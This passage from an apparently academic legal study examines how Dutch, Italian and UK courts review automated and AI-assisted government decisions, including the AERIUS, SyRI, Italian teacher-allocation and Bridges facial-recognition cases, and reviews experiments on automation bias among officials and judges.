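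But the test measures only how much a decision depends on a score, not whether the score is reliable enough to justify that dependence. Suppose one office follows a score that independent testers have found to be right in 99% of cases. Another office gives a worthless score a weight of one third and relies on other evidence for the rest. The first office draws strongly on its score and needs the safeguards. The second may not need them, although its reliance on the score is much harder to justify.

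It still makes sense to begin with dependence, because officials who almost always follow a score are unlikely to notice its mistakes, so the claimant has more need of an explanation and a way to contest the result. The safeguards also partly address accuracy, because the law must require sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors.

Measuring how strongly decisions draw on a score does not establish whether an official could treat a particular score as correct. Article 22 may allow the office to act on a flag that nobody has checked if a statute authorises the system and the claimant can ask for a human review. An office could also do better on the test by telling officials to reject one flag in five at random. This would reduce its measured dependence, but it would free some fraudsters and some honest claimants from suspicion without anyone having looked at their files.

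## Automated agency decisions before Dutch and Italian courts

Even if a statute lets an authority act on output that no official has checked, the authority may still have to explain how the output came about. Dutch courts require it to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision, so that people can look for mistakes themselves. Italian courts require both disclosure and an official who can confirm or reject the result.

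The software in the leading cases followed rules that people had written, so someone could in principle always explain what it had done. Authorities now also use some systems whose output cannot always be explained this way.

### Nitrogen permits and the AERIUS software

Nitrogen from manure, traffic and industry settles on Dutch heaths and bogs and damages them. In July 2015 the Dutch government started a programme, known as the PAS, to reduce these deposits while leaving room for new farms and roads. It estimated how far deposits would fall and let new projects use up part of the expected fall. Software called AERIUS did the calculations and kept the accounts:

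1. The applicant used AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen the project would add to each hectare of sensitive habitat.
2. A project that added no more than 0.05 moles per hectare per year, less than a gram of nitrogen, could go ahead. Up to 1 mole, the applicant normally only had to notify the authorities. Anything above that needed a permit.
3. For a permit, AERIUS showed whether the extra nitrogen fitted within the room that the programme had set aside for that hectare.
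4. If it did, the province could grant the permit by referring to the programme's general environmental assessment. AERIUS then deducted the amount from the remaining room.

Nobody had to assess separately how nitrogen from that farm would affect the habitat. By the end of 2016, farmers and developers had submitted 4,299 permit applications and 3,103 notifications.

An environmental group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged permits for farms near two bogs. The Council of State (Raad van State), the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled on 17 May 2017 in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (Raad van State, 2017). It accepted that the computer program AERIUS made decisions more efficient. But it said that outsiders might not be able to see the choices, data and assumptions behind a permit. The program could then be a "black box" to them, which would put them in an unequal position in court.

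The court therefore required the responsible ministers to publish those choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and on their own initiative. People had to be able to assess the published material, themselves or through an expert, and dispute it with reasons. The judge also had to be able to use it to review the permit.

The ministers responsible for the programme had this duty, although the provinces issued the permits. Giving the ministers the duty avoids the problem in the SCHUFA case, where the bank could not explain a score that the credit agency had calculated.

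The group's main objection shows why such disclosure is useful. According to the official calculations, nitrogen emissions had fallen between 2000 and 2012, but the group pointed out that the measured concentration of ammonia in the air had stopped falling in 2000. The authorities replied that they had allowed for this and used cautious estimates. The disagreement mattered because annual deposits were supposed to fall by 385 moles per hectare by 2030, and the programme's own measures accounted for only about 75 of those moles. Most of the rest depended on existing policies working as expected.

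An official who carefully checked one farm's application would probably not have noticed this problem, because it lay in an assumption behind every permit. People who check individual results are poor at finding such errors, and outsiders with access to the assumptions have a better chance of finding them.

The court did not require officials to do more checking themselves. It even accepted an arrangement under which a province that did not reply within four weeks automatically agreed to another province's standard permits.

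### How far the duty to disclose goes

The Raad van State (2018) limited the duty a year later, in a case about a motorway link near Rotterdam. Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink explain the limit in *Case 3* (Zußner and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of how courts in different countries would treat a faulty algorithm for assigning teachers. An authority does not automatically have to disclose standard input data unrelated to the decision. It must provide the source code to people who need it to support an appeal, but they have to ask in good time and, if possible, specify what they want. The authority in the motorway case had submitted about 1,500 pages of input data.

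Under this limit, authorities do not have to publish everything. But people without an expert may not know what to request, which partly recreates the difficulty German drivers face with speed cameras.

The Dutch Supreme Court extended the approach to automated property valuation on 17 August 2018. Municipalities estimate the value of every home and use the result for local taxes. *Van black box naar glass box* (2023) describes how models estimate these values from market data and each property's characteristics. The court held that when a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, a person must be able to check the choices, data and assumptions behind it. Otherwise, she and the authority would again be in unequal positions.

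Suppose a model values a house at €400,000 because the municipality's records list its floor space as 140 square metres. If the owner sees the recorded floor space, she can prove with a floor plan that the house has only 120 square metres. If the model instead overestimates what buyers pay for a garden, she may need an expert and the sale prices of many other houses to prove the error. Disclosure helps her in both cases, but much more in the first.

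*Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2*, the Council of State's ruling of 29 May 2019, held that authorities could not base permits on the nitrogen programme, because the programme had counted on future benefits that were not certain enough. The ruling followed the Court of Justice's answers, in November 2018, to the Council's questions about EU nature protection law. The permits would have been unlawful even if AERIUS had calculated every deposit correctly, because the programme should not have created the room for deposits that AERIUS was allocating.

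### SyRI and the secret risk model

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud, was much closer to the imaginary benefits office. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could ask the responsible minister to link and analyse their files. The law allowed so many types of data that the court found it hard to imagine any personal data SyRI could not use.

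The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes software that gave people points for indicators of possible fraud, such as two benefit recipients who had registered at different addresses but seemed to live together. Less likely indicators earned more points. If someone's score reached a fixed cut-off, staff at a government inspectorate looked at the data and tried to remove false positives. The minister could then send the participating authorities a risk report, which meant that the person was worth investigating.

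The authorities could not base a penalty on the risk report alone. But the minister could keep the report for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned. The model, its indicators and the data used in each project were secret.

Several civil society groups sued the state, and the court ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to interfere with private life and did not object to risk profiles in general. But it found the scheme "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and held that the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention.

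The state said the inspectorate had validated the model. The court could not accept this as a safeguard, since neither the legislation nor the evidence showed how the inspectorate had done it. The court was also worried about discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Without seeing the indicators, nobody could tell whether the model treated low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

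The court also considered the human check insufficient because the way staff made the final selection was secret too. An outsider could not tell whether they had examined each case or approved whatever the software produced.

The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI did not bind the groups or the people whose interests they represented. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal. The groups still did not see the risk models, because the court refused to order the state to disclose them.

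In SyRI, the court reviewed the whole scheme and left open whether its risk reports were automated decisions under the GDPR. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on when an official may rely on such a report, although it is often cited as a case about automated decisions. If an investigator had received a report, visited the claimant and found strong evidence of fraud, he would not have relied on the software automatically, but the scheme would still have violated Article 8 ECHR.

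### The teachers whom an algorithm sent far from home

Italy's leading cases began with a school reform in 2015. The education ministry hired teachers throughout the country and used an algorithm to match them to vacancies. Some highly ranked teachers ended up in distant provinces, or in a type of school they had not wanted, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they would have preferred. In 2016 the ministry also used an algorithm to decide transfers.

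An algorithm can give a higher-ranked teacher a worse result than a lower-ranked one even if it follows the ranking in every round. Suppose Carla ranks above Paolo and both want to work in Naples. In the first round only Milan has a vacancy, so the algorithm gives it to Carla because she ranks higher. A post in Naples opens in the second round, and Paolo gets it because Carla already has a job.

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled in April 2019 (no. 2270) for a group of teachers in a dispute over posts assigned by an algorithm. It accepted automation as useful for processing large numbers of similar applications. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, so the ministry had to be able to explain it in ordinary language. People had to be able to find out who had designed it, what data it used and what priorities it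 applied, and a judge had to be able to review it fully. Nobody could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and the court held that this was enough to make the procedure unlawful.

In December 2019 the Council dealt with the transfers (no. 8472) and set out three conditions for automated decisions:

- **Knowability:** people must be able to learn that the authority used an algorithm and understand the logic behind it.
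- **Non-exclusivity:** the algorithm must not be the only decision-maker, so a person must be able to check its result and confirm or reject it.
- **Non-discrimination:** the authority must take steps to prevent discriminatory results, including by correcting inaccurate data.

The Council also rejected trade secrets as an excuse for nondisclosure. In its view, a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires. This is stricter than the rule for credit scores, under which a court or data protection authority weighs the company's secrets against the individual's interest.

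### Later Italian rulings and Law 132

The Council of State repeated the three conditions in February 2020 (no. 881). The 2023 public procurement code made them statutory for automated tender procedures. It requires authorities that buy or develop systems for these procedures to make sure that the source code and documentation are available.

In November 2022, a court in Naples applied the approach to the judge's own work (no. 7003). In the Italian part of *Case 3*, Stefano D'Ancona explains that the court must assess whether the automated process was correct in all its components. The judge may be the first person to examine the matter, so if the judge simply accepted the result, no human would have assessed it.

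D'Ancona adds that authorities may leave a decision to an algorithm only if a law provides for this or the person affected has consented. If there is no such law and the authority cannot show that an official contributed, the person can have the decision annulled. This puts the burden of proof on the authority, which has the records.

Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on AI, took effect that October. It allows public authorities to use AI to work faster and improve their services, but they must let people know how the AI works and be able to trace its use. AI may only support an official's decision, and the official remains solely responsible for that decision. A separate rule reserves judicial decisions to judges.

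The text of Law 132 is stricter on AI than the 2019 rulings, which allowed an algorithm to produce the decision as long as someone could reject it. But the law adopts the AI Act's definition of AI, which is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. The software in the teacher cases might therefore fall outside that definition, and the 2019 conditions would still matter for such programs.

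Like the Luxembourg judgment on airline passengers, the Italian rulings and Law 132 leave open how thorough the official's check must be. One official could approve thousands of teacher assignments in an afternoon and would formally be responsible for all of them.

### Disclosure with or without a human check

Dutch law generally does not require an official to check an automated decision before the authority issues it. The GDPR sets some limits, which Jak (2018) discusses in *Een black box voor een black box?*, but national law can make exceptions. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that the authority must fully reconsider a decision when someone objects, and that only people can do this. A Dutch official may therefore first see a case after the decision has taken effect.

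An authority saves a great deal of work if it reviews automated decisions only when someone objects. If it makes 10,000 decisions and 300 people object, its staff reconsider 300 files. But if 500 decisions were wrong and only 100 of the people affected object, the other 400 mistakes remain. Some of those 400 people may not have understood the decision, and others may have assumed the computer was right.

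Under the Dutch approach, the imaginary benefits office might defend its unchecked decision if it had disclosed how the system worked and what data it held about the claimant, and if an official reconsidered the case after she objected. If the office kept the system secret, a court would probably annul the decision for lack of proper reasons. Under the Italian approach, disclosure alone would not be enough, because no official could have rejected the flag.

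A human check is most useful for errors in an individual case. An official who opens the file might see that the claimant's supposed partner is her lodger. Disclosure is better at exposing errors that affect everyone, such as the doubtful assumption about nitrogen, but someone needs the time and money to look for them. Campaign groups did so in the AERIUS and SyRI cases, but a claimant who has just lost her housing payment is unlikely to read 1,500 pages of data.

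An official could discover the problem in Carla's case without the source code, by searching the list for lower-ranked teachers who got posts she had wanted. But he would need to know the rules to tell whether the software had made a mistake or the ministry had deliberately chosen to fill the posts in two rounds.

### If nobody can explain the output

Some machine-learning systems produce scores that even their developers cannot explain. A benefits office using such a system could still satisfy part of the Dutch test by publishing what the system was trained to predict, which past cases it learned from, where the cut-off lies and how often its flags were wrong in tests. This information might show, for example, that most of the past cases came from poor neighbourhoods because investigators had mainly looked there.

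The claimant would still not know why the system had flagged her. She might learn more if the office ran the system again with one detail changed. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation for credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But if the flag depended on a combination of 50 details, changing them one at a time might reveal nothing.

The SyRI judgment leaves some room for systems like this. The Hague District Court objected that the legislation provided neither insight into the model nor other safeguards to compensate. This suggests that strong safeguards might sometimes make up for a missing explanation, though the court did not say which ones. Independent testing would be an obvious candidate, but it could show only that a system is usually right, not that it was right about a particular claimant.

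The 2019 Italian rulings are harder to reconcile with unexplained output. If an algorithm is an administrative rule that the authority must be able to put into words, an authority that cannot do so fails the first condition. The official's judgment may not make up for the missing explanation, because to reject an unexplained fraud flag she would have to investigate the claim herself.

Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, describe decisions that rest on largely automated findings, which the official "pushing the final button" can hardly double-check. The official may be unable to search all the databases by hand, or may not have the time. Galetta and Hofmann still think that existing legal principles can cope with AI. They want legislation to define in some detail what a system may do, and authorities to give detailed reasons for each decision, especially about the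 information and data they used.

In 2018, the Council of State's advisory division similarly advised the Dutch government that authorities should explain which algorithms they had used and which data they had taken from other authorities (Raad van State, 2018). The Council later published *Digitalisering*, on digital government, which also raises the question of whether existing administrative law is good enough for reviewing algorithmic decisions.

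Detailed reasons would solve much of the problem if they could justify the decision without the score. If the office's letter cites bank statements and a false tenancy agreement, the claimant can dispute that evidence. It then hardly matters why the software flagged her, because the office used the score only to decide whom to investigate.

But an official could also accept the score first and find reasons afterwards. Suppose 1,000 claimants each share an address with another adult, and the system flags 40 of them. The office stops paying those 40 and tells each one that the shared address was the reason. That cannot be the full explanation, because the office still pays the other 960. A court that saw only one letter would not notice this, so it would also need to know how the office treated similar claimants whom the system did not flag.

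A stricter rule would make the authority lose whenever nobody can justify the result. Zußner describes Austrian law in roughly these terms. An Austrian administrative court must establish the facts and give its own reasons, and it may not simply adopt the algorithm's result. If it cannot explain why a teacher did worse than lower-ranked competitors, it must find the decision unlawful and replace it. Under this rule, the benefits office could still use an unexplained flag to choose which claims to investigate, but it could stop a payment only if the investigation produced reasons independent of the flag.

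## Officials who sign AI recommendations in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, a benefits claimant loses her specific rights against automated decisions once an official is meaningfully involved. If an AI system recommends stopping her payment and an official reads the file and agrees, the rules on automated decisions do not specify how much he must first know about the system. An English court would probably apply the duty to inquire, a public-law rule best known from a 1976 dispute about grammar schools. Legal scholars disagree about whether courts apply that duty strictly enough to decisions that rely on AI.

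### What the 2026 rules leave out

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Data protection and privacy*, has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The old article prohibited most significant automated decisions, whereas the new ones generally allow them with safeguards and do not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

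Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 22C requires the authority to tell the person about it and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B adds conditions for sensitive data, such as health records.

The Article 22C safeguards do not apply if an official was meaningfully involved, even if the official would have decided differently without the AI's recommendation. Under these rules, an office must tell claimants about the automated decision if its software stops payments by itself, but not if its officials read the file and then follow the software. Claimants may be treated better when an official reads the file. But if the software's score is wrong, the claimant may never learn that there was a score.

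The Act does not say how much human involvement is meaningful. It only requires whoever assesses this to consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, produced the decision. Ministers may also define meaningful involvement in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The Act requires much less of the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Apparently, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

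In September 2026 a parliamentary committee said that a reviewer should have enough information and independence to form an objective view, and that a person's "mere presence" is not enough (Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs the power and time to act on that view.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The deadline for the government's reply has passed without any commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, by the campaign group Privacy International.

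A strict definition of meaningful involvement would bring more decisions under the safeguards. It would not help a claimant whose official was competent, independent and unhurried but knew nothing about the system's error rate. That claimant would have to rely on the duty to inquire.

### The minister and the grammar schools

In 1975 the council in Tameside, near Manchester, planned to replace its grammar schools, which selected their pupils, with non-selective comprehensive schools. The education minister approved the plan. The opposition won the local elections in May 1976 and decided to keep the five grammar schools for the time being. It had until September to fill 240 selective places, out of about 3,000 school places that year, and intended to choose pupils by reports, records and interviews.

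The minister could intervene only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. He ordered it to carry out the old plan. He thought there was too little time to select pupils, particularly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate.

The House of Lords ruled for the council in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976). Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that the minister failed on the second point because, although he knew about the teachers' threat, he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

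Similarly, an official who knows that a fraud-scoring system has flagged a claimant learns little from the flag unless he also knows how often such flags are wrong. He may also mistake the score for an answer to the legal question, which is whether the claimant is entitled to the money. A typical fraud score measures how closely her claim resembles past cases of fraud.

Another judge, Lord Wilberforce, said that a minister may evaluate the facts himself, but a court must check that the facts on which his judgment depends exist and that he took them into account. Three of the minister's other points, about staff appointments, building contracts and preparations for courses, had already failed in the lower courts.

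### How little inquiry the courts require

Later courts have interpreted the duty narrowly. In 2012 archaeologists found the remains of King Richard III under a car park in Leicester. Their licence provided for his reburial in Leicester Cathedral, but a group that included distant relatives argued that the justice minister could not make an informed decision without first consulting the public and the king's relatives.

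The High Court rejected this in *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014). It held that an authority generally decides for itself what to investigate and how thoroughly. A court may intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. Lawyers call this lenient standard *Wednesbury* review, after a 1947 case.

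To apply the test, the High Court first established what the minister had known, including the views of the Church and the Queen and the strong feelings in Leicester and York. It then asked whether a reasonable minister with that knowledge could have gone ahead without finding out more. The court found that he could, partly because the group's lawyer could not name any significant fact that the minister had missed. A benefits claimant might be able to name one, such as a high AI error rate for claims like hers.

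In *Balajigari & Ors v SSHD* (2019), the Home Office had refused migrants permanent residence because it thought they had dishonestly misreported their earnings. Their lawyers argued that the Home Office should first have asked the tax authority, HMRC, how it had dealt with the errors in their tax returns. The Court of Appeal repeated the principles from 2014, including one that helps claimants: the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that it has all the relevant information. But the court held that the Home Office did not have to ask HMRC.

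One reason was that the migrants knew what HMRC had done in their own cases and could tell the Home Office themselves. The court did require the Home Office to tell the migrants what it suspected and let them respond before it refused their applications.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI. If the benefits office warns the claimant that it suspects her of living with a partner, she can show that the man is her lodger. But she cannot tell the office how often the system makes mistakes, because only the office or its supplier can find that out. A chance to respond therefore does not replace an inquiry into the system.

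A hearing before the decision would still be valuable, especially if the decision stops a payment. The Court of Appeal observed that people who have already decided may unconsciously defend their decision. The four safeguards in Article 22C could all come after the decision, but the common-law duty of fairness usually requires a hearing first, whether or not the authority used AI.

The principle about wide discretion may give little help to a benefits claimant, since the rules on entitlement often leave officials few choices. It would help more if a council used AI to choose which families receive money from a limited emergency fund.

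### Craig's doubt and Huq's answer

Paul Craig, who wrote the textbook *Administrative Law*, argues that the duty to inquire should demand more when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq reports that Craig doubts whether *Wednesbury* review is strict enough. Craig suggests that judges instead look more closely when AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests.

Huq agrees that authorities may have to find out more, but he thinks the existing threshold can require it. If an official relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's suitability and reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational. The inquiries an official must make would therefore depend on the statute and on how, and how much, the official used the recommendation.

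The 2014 judgment partly supports Huq. The High Court asked whether a rational decision-maker, "in this statutory context", could act without considering the missing facts or, if he did not know them, without taking reasonable steps to find out. An official therefore cannot defend his decision just by saying that nobody gave him the error rate.

The two positions should usually lead to the same result when an official stops a payment because of a score the authority knows nothing about. They are more likely to lead to different results when the authority has made some inquiries, but poor ones.

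### What an official should know about a fraud score

Suppose a system scores claims for fraud risk from 0 to 100 and recommends stopping payment at 80 or above. A self-employed cleaner's claim scores 87. The official reads her file, finds no other sign of fraud and follows the recommendation.

The supplier tested the system on 10,000 past claims, nearly all from people with ordinary jobs. Investigators found that 100 of the 500 people it flagged were honest, including 30 of the 50 who were self-employed. The system also had no data from claimants' paper letters, and the cleaner's file contains a letter explaining an unusual payment into her account.

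An official who knew only the overall figure would think she was probably guilty, but one who also knew the figure for self-employed people would see that the flag was probably wrong. Fifty people is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the overall figure is unreliable here.

No court has decided such a case, but the two positions would probably have these results:

| What the official did not find out | Existing threshold, as Huq interprets it | Closer review, as Craig suggests |
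|---|---|---|
| How often flags are wrong overall | Probably unlawful, because the score decided the case | Almost certainly unlawful |
| That the supplier had tested few claims like hers | Probably lawful if the official knew the overall error rate and had no reason to doubt it | Probably unlawful |
| That most flags on self-employed people were wrong | Unlawful if the authority had the figure or good reason to look for it, otherwise doubtful | Probably unlawful |
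| That the system had no data from her letter | Probably unlawful, because the letter was in the file | Almost certainly unlawful |

The second and third rows illustrate the disagreement. An office that had read the supplier's summary could say that a reasonable authority might be satisfied with an error rate of one in five. On that view, asking for separate results for self-employed people would be sensible but not legally required. Under closer review, a judge could decide independently whether the summary was good enough, given that the claimant might lose her home.

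On either view, these omissions would hardly matter if other evidence in the file justified stopping the payment without the score.

Judges can adopt Huq's approach without changing the established threshold, which is a practical advantage. But it leaves the authority largely free to decide how thoroughly to investigate, and an authority that has paid for a system may not want to discover its faults. The High Court's restraint also made more sense in a political dispute about where to bury a king than it would for an error rate, which is much more like the facts that Lord Wilberforce thought a court should check.

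Closer review would require judges to assess how well someone tested the software, and many would need expert help. They could limit the difficulty by asking only whether the authority had obtained suitable tests, without deciding how accurate the system was.

An ordinary caseworker cannot audit software, and it would be wasteful for hundreds of them to try. The authority could test the system once and give its staff a page of results, including the groups for which the system works badly. That page has to reach the people who sign the decisions. In the cleaner's case, it would not help if only the department that bought the system knew that it works badly for self-employed claimants.

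The developers also made some of the choices behind the recommendation, such as which past cases to use. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, calls systems that assist officials "augmented" decision-making systems and concludes that the law on delegating public decisions will have serious difficulty accommodating algorithms. But according to the summary of his talk at CIPIL, a research centre in Cambridge, officials may sometimes properly defer to developers' expertise. Deferring seems reasonable if the developer provides good test results, but much less so if it refuses to provide any.

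### The police force that never tested for bias

English law already imposes a stricter duty to inquire into discrimination than into other faults. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, including on grounds of race and sex. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

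South Wales Police used cameras and software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged two deployments, in December 2017 and March 2018. He argued that the police had never properly checked whether the software was biased, without claiming that it was.

The police pointed to a human check: two people, including at least one police officer, had to decide to act on a match before anyone stopped a passer-by. This had impressed the lower court, but the Court of Appeal held that it did not satisfy the equality duty. People also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and checking individual matches did not give the police the missing information about bias.

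An officer had reviewed 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018 and reported no sign of bias:

| | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |

Many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist whose faces had unusually generic features. But the main problem was that the officer did not know how many men and women had walked past without causing an alert, because the system deleted their data almost immediately. If the cameras had scanned 60,000 men and 60,000 women, the software would have wrongly flagged 0.21% of the men and 0.14% of the women. If they had scanned 90,000 men and 30,000 women, it would have wrongly flagged 0.14% of the men and 0.28% of the women.

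The deletion protected people's privacy, but the Court of Appeal thought the software still needed testing for built-in bias. The manufacturer said its training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but it kept the details secret for commercial reasons. An expert for Bridges replied that the police could not rule out bias without those details. The court did not choose between the experts because it thought doing so would be inappropriate in judicial review. It held that commercial secrecy might be understandable but did not release the police from their own duty.

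The court declared that the police had breached the equality duty because they had not done everything they reasonably could. It did not find that the software was biased. Running a trial did not excuse the police, since a trial is a good time to collect the relevant information.

This is more demanding than *Wednesbury* review. If relevant information is missing, the authority must take reasonable steps to obtain it, and the court checks whether it did. The duty also applies to the system as a whole, so an official's care cannot make up for the authority's failure to test the system.

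But the duty covers only characteristics that the Equality Act protects, which do not include being self-employed. The cleaner could use *Bridges* if the authority had never checked the system for sex or race bias, even if the system later proved unbiased. A failure to test it properly on self-employed people would not be enough. An authority that had checked carefully for bias could meet the duty even if the system was equally unreliable for everyone.

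### Proving that an official relied too heavily on AI

The claimant could also use other grounds of judicial review. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, consider which of them might catch automation bias, though they note that courts had not yet applied them to it:

- **Relevant considerations:** the official followed the score and overlooked something he had to consider, such as the cleaner's letter.
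- **Irrelevant considerations or factual error:** he used the output for a decision it was not designed to support, for example by stopping payments because of a score meant for selecting random checks.
- **Fettering discretion:** he followed every recommendation without thinking, although the law required him to exercise his own judgment.
- **Duty to inquire:** he relied so heavily on the output that he did not learn enough about the facts.

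The first ground is often the easiest to prove. If the official ignored the letter, the court need not establish whether the official trusted the computer too much or was careless. Fettering is harder to prove. Kazim and Tomlinson expect few officials to admit doing whatever the computer says, so a claimant would usually need figures showing how often officials departed from the recommendations. The authority may not have collected these figures in enough detail, or may not have published them.

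She also cannot assume that automation bias occurred just because an official used a computer, since experiments have not always found it. The duty to inquire avoids some of this difficulty, because a court can look at what the authority knew about the system without working out what the official was thinking.

But she must first discover that the office used AI. The Article 22C right to information does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know when AI affects them. The Public Law Project, in *How can government avoid the next Horizon scandal*, wants a statutory duty to tell people that an authority used an automated tool in their case, and how. Such a duty would make the other grounds much more useful, because the claimant would know to ask what tests the authority had seen.

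Even if she wins, the court will normally send the decision back without deciding whether she committed fraud. The office can then obtain the error rates, look at the cleaner's letter and decide again, and it may still lawfully stop her payment if it finds good evidence of fraud. The court must usually refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway. British claimants can often appeal to a tribunal that examines the facts for itself, so the duty to inquire matters most where no such appeal exists.

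## What experiments show about human checking of algorithmic advice

Several of the legal tests assume that a person who reviews a computer's result can catch its mistakes. Examples are the Luxembourg rule on airline passengers and the British exception for meaningful human involvement. If officials usually accept wrong results, their checks protect people much less than these tests assume.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists first noticed it in aircraft cockpits, and Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 2012 review of 74 papers that found it in many fields. An official may follow wrong advice, such as a false fraud alert, or may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both mistakes seem more likely when people are overloaded or the result is hard to check. Until recently, hardly any of this research involved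 public administration.

### Dutch civil servants and the teachers' contracts

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021. The 2,854 participants played members of a school board deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a human resources officer's written evaluation of each teacher and a number predicting how well the teacher would perform. The researchers told one group that an algorithm had produced the number and the other that a human expert had.

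In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the human expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm less often. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare-allowance affair became a national scandal, and the researchers think the scandal made the civil servants wary.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest predicted performance had a Moroccan name instead of a Dutch one. These participants were more likely to follow the prediction, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, possibly also because of the scandal.

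These results offer only limited reassurance about human checking. The experiments compared trust in algorithms with trust in experts, so someone who accepted every prediction from both would show no difference. An official who accepts a mistaken prediction can still harm a benefits claimant, even if the official would have believed a colleague's mistaken tip just as readily. The participants were also new to the algorithm, and officials who have used a system for years and rarely seen it fail may trust it more.

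### Judges who see a risk score

Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without a deposit or to require cash bail. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge only in a random half. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases:

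| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required no deposit when the tool recommended none | 85% | 89% |

Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in three quarters of cases, but they matched almost as often when the judges had not seen it. The recommendation therefore changed the outcome in only a small share of cases, and the agreement rate alone does not show that judges relied on it heavily.

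It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because nobody knows how a person would have behaved without cash bail if the judge required it. Random selection still lets researchers estimate the tool's effect. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases without the tool and 1,000 with it, and in each group 800 people would cause no trouble if released without a deposit. If she releases 600 of those 800 in the first group and 580 in the second, she needlessly requires bail from 200 people in the first and 220 in the second. The researchers do not know the figure of 800, but they can count the people who were released without a deposit and caused no trouble. Since chance makes the two groups alike, the difference of 20 is a fair estimate of the tool's effect on needless bail.

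With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. The judge was not reliably right when she rejected a recommendation. But if the court had followed the tool in every case, it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on judges and risk scores, nearly all of it American. They found that the scores had at most modest effects and that judges often overrode them. They found no sign of over-reliance, and in one study the scores' influence declined over time.

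But judges can override an algorithm often without correcting its errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. Those judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Kazim and Tomlinson cite research finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to depart from the recommendation and impose harsher conditions when a moderate-risk defendant was black than when a similar defendant was white.

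### Polish job centres and the missing error rate

Polish job centre clerks overrode their software far less often than American judges overrode theirs. Between 2014 and 2019, the job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, according to early statistics, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

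This figure often serves as proof that the clerks accepted whatever the computer produced. It cannot prove that by itself, because a system that is nearly always right needs few corrections. Suppose clerks change 100 of 10,000 results:

| Wrong results among the 10,000 | Largest share of them that the clerks can have corrected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 500 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 5% |

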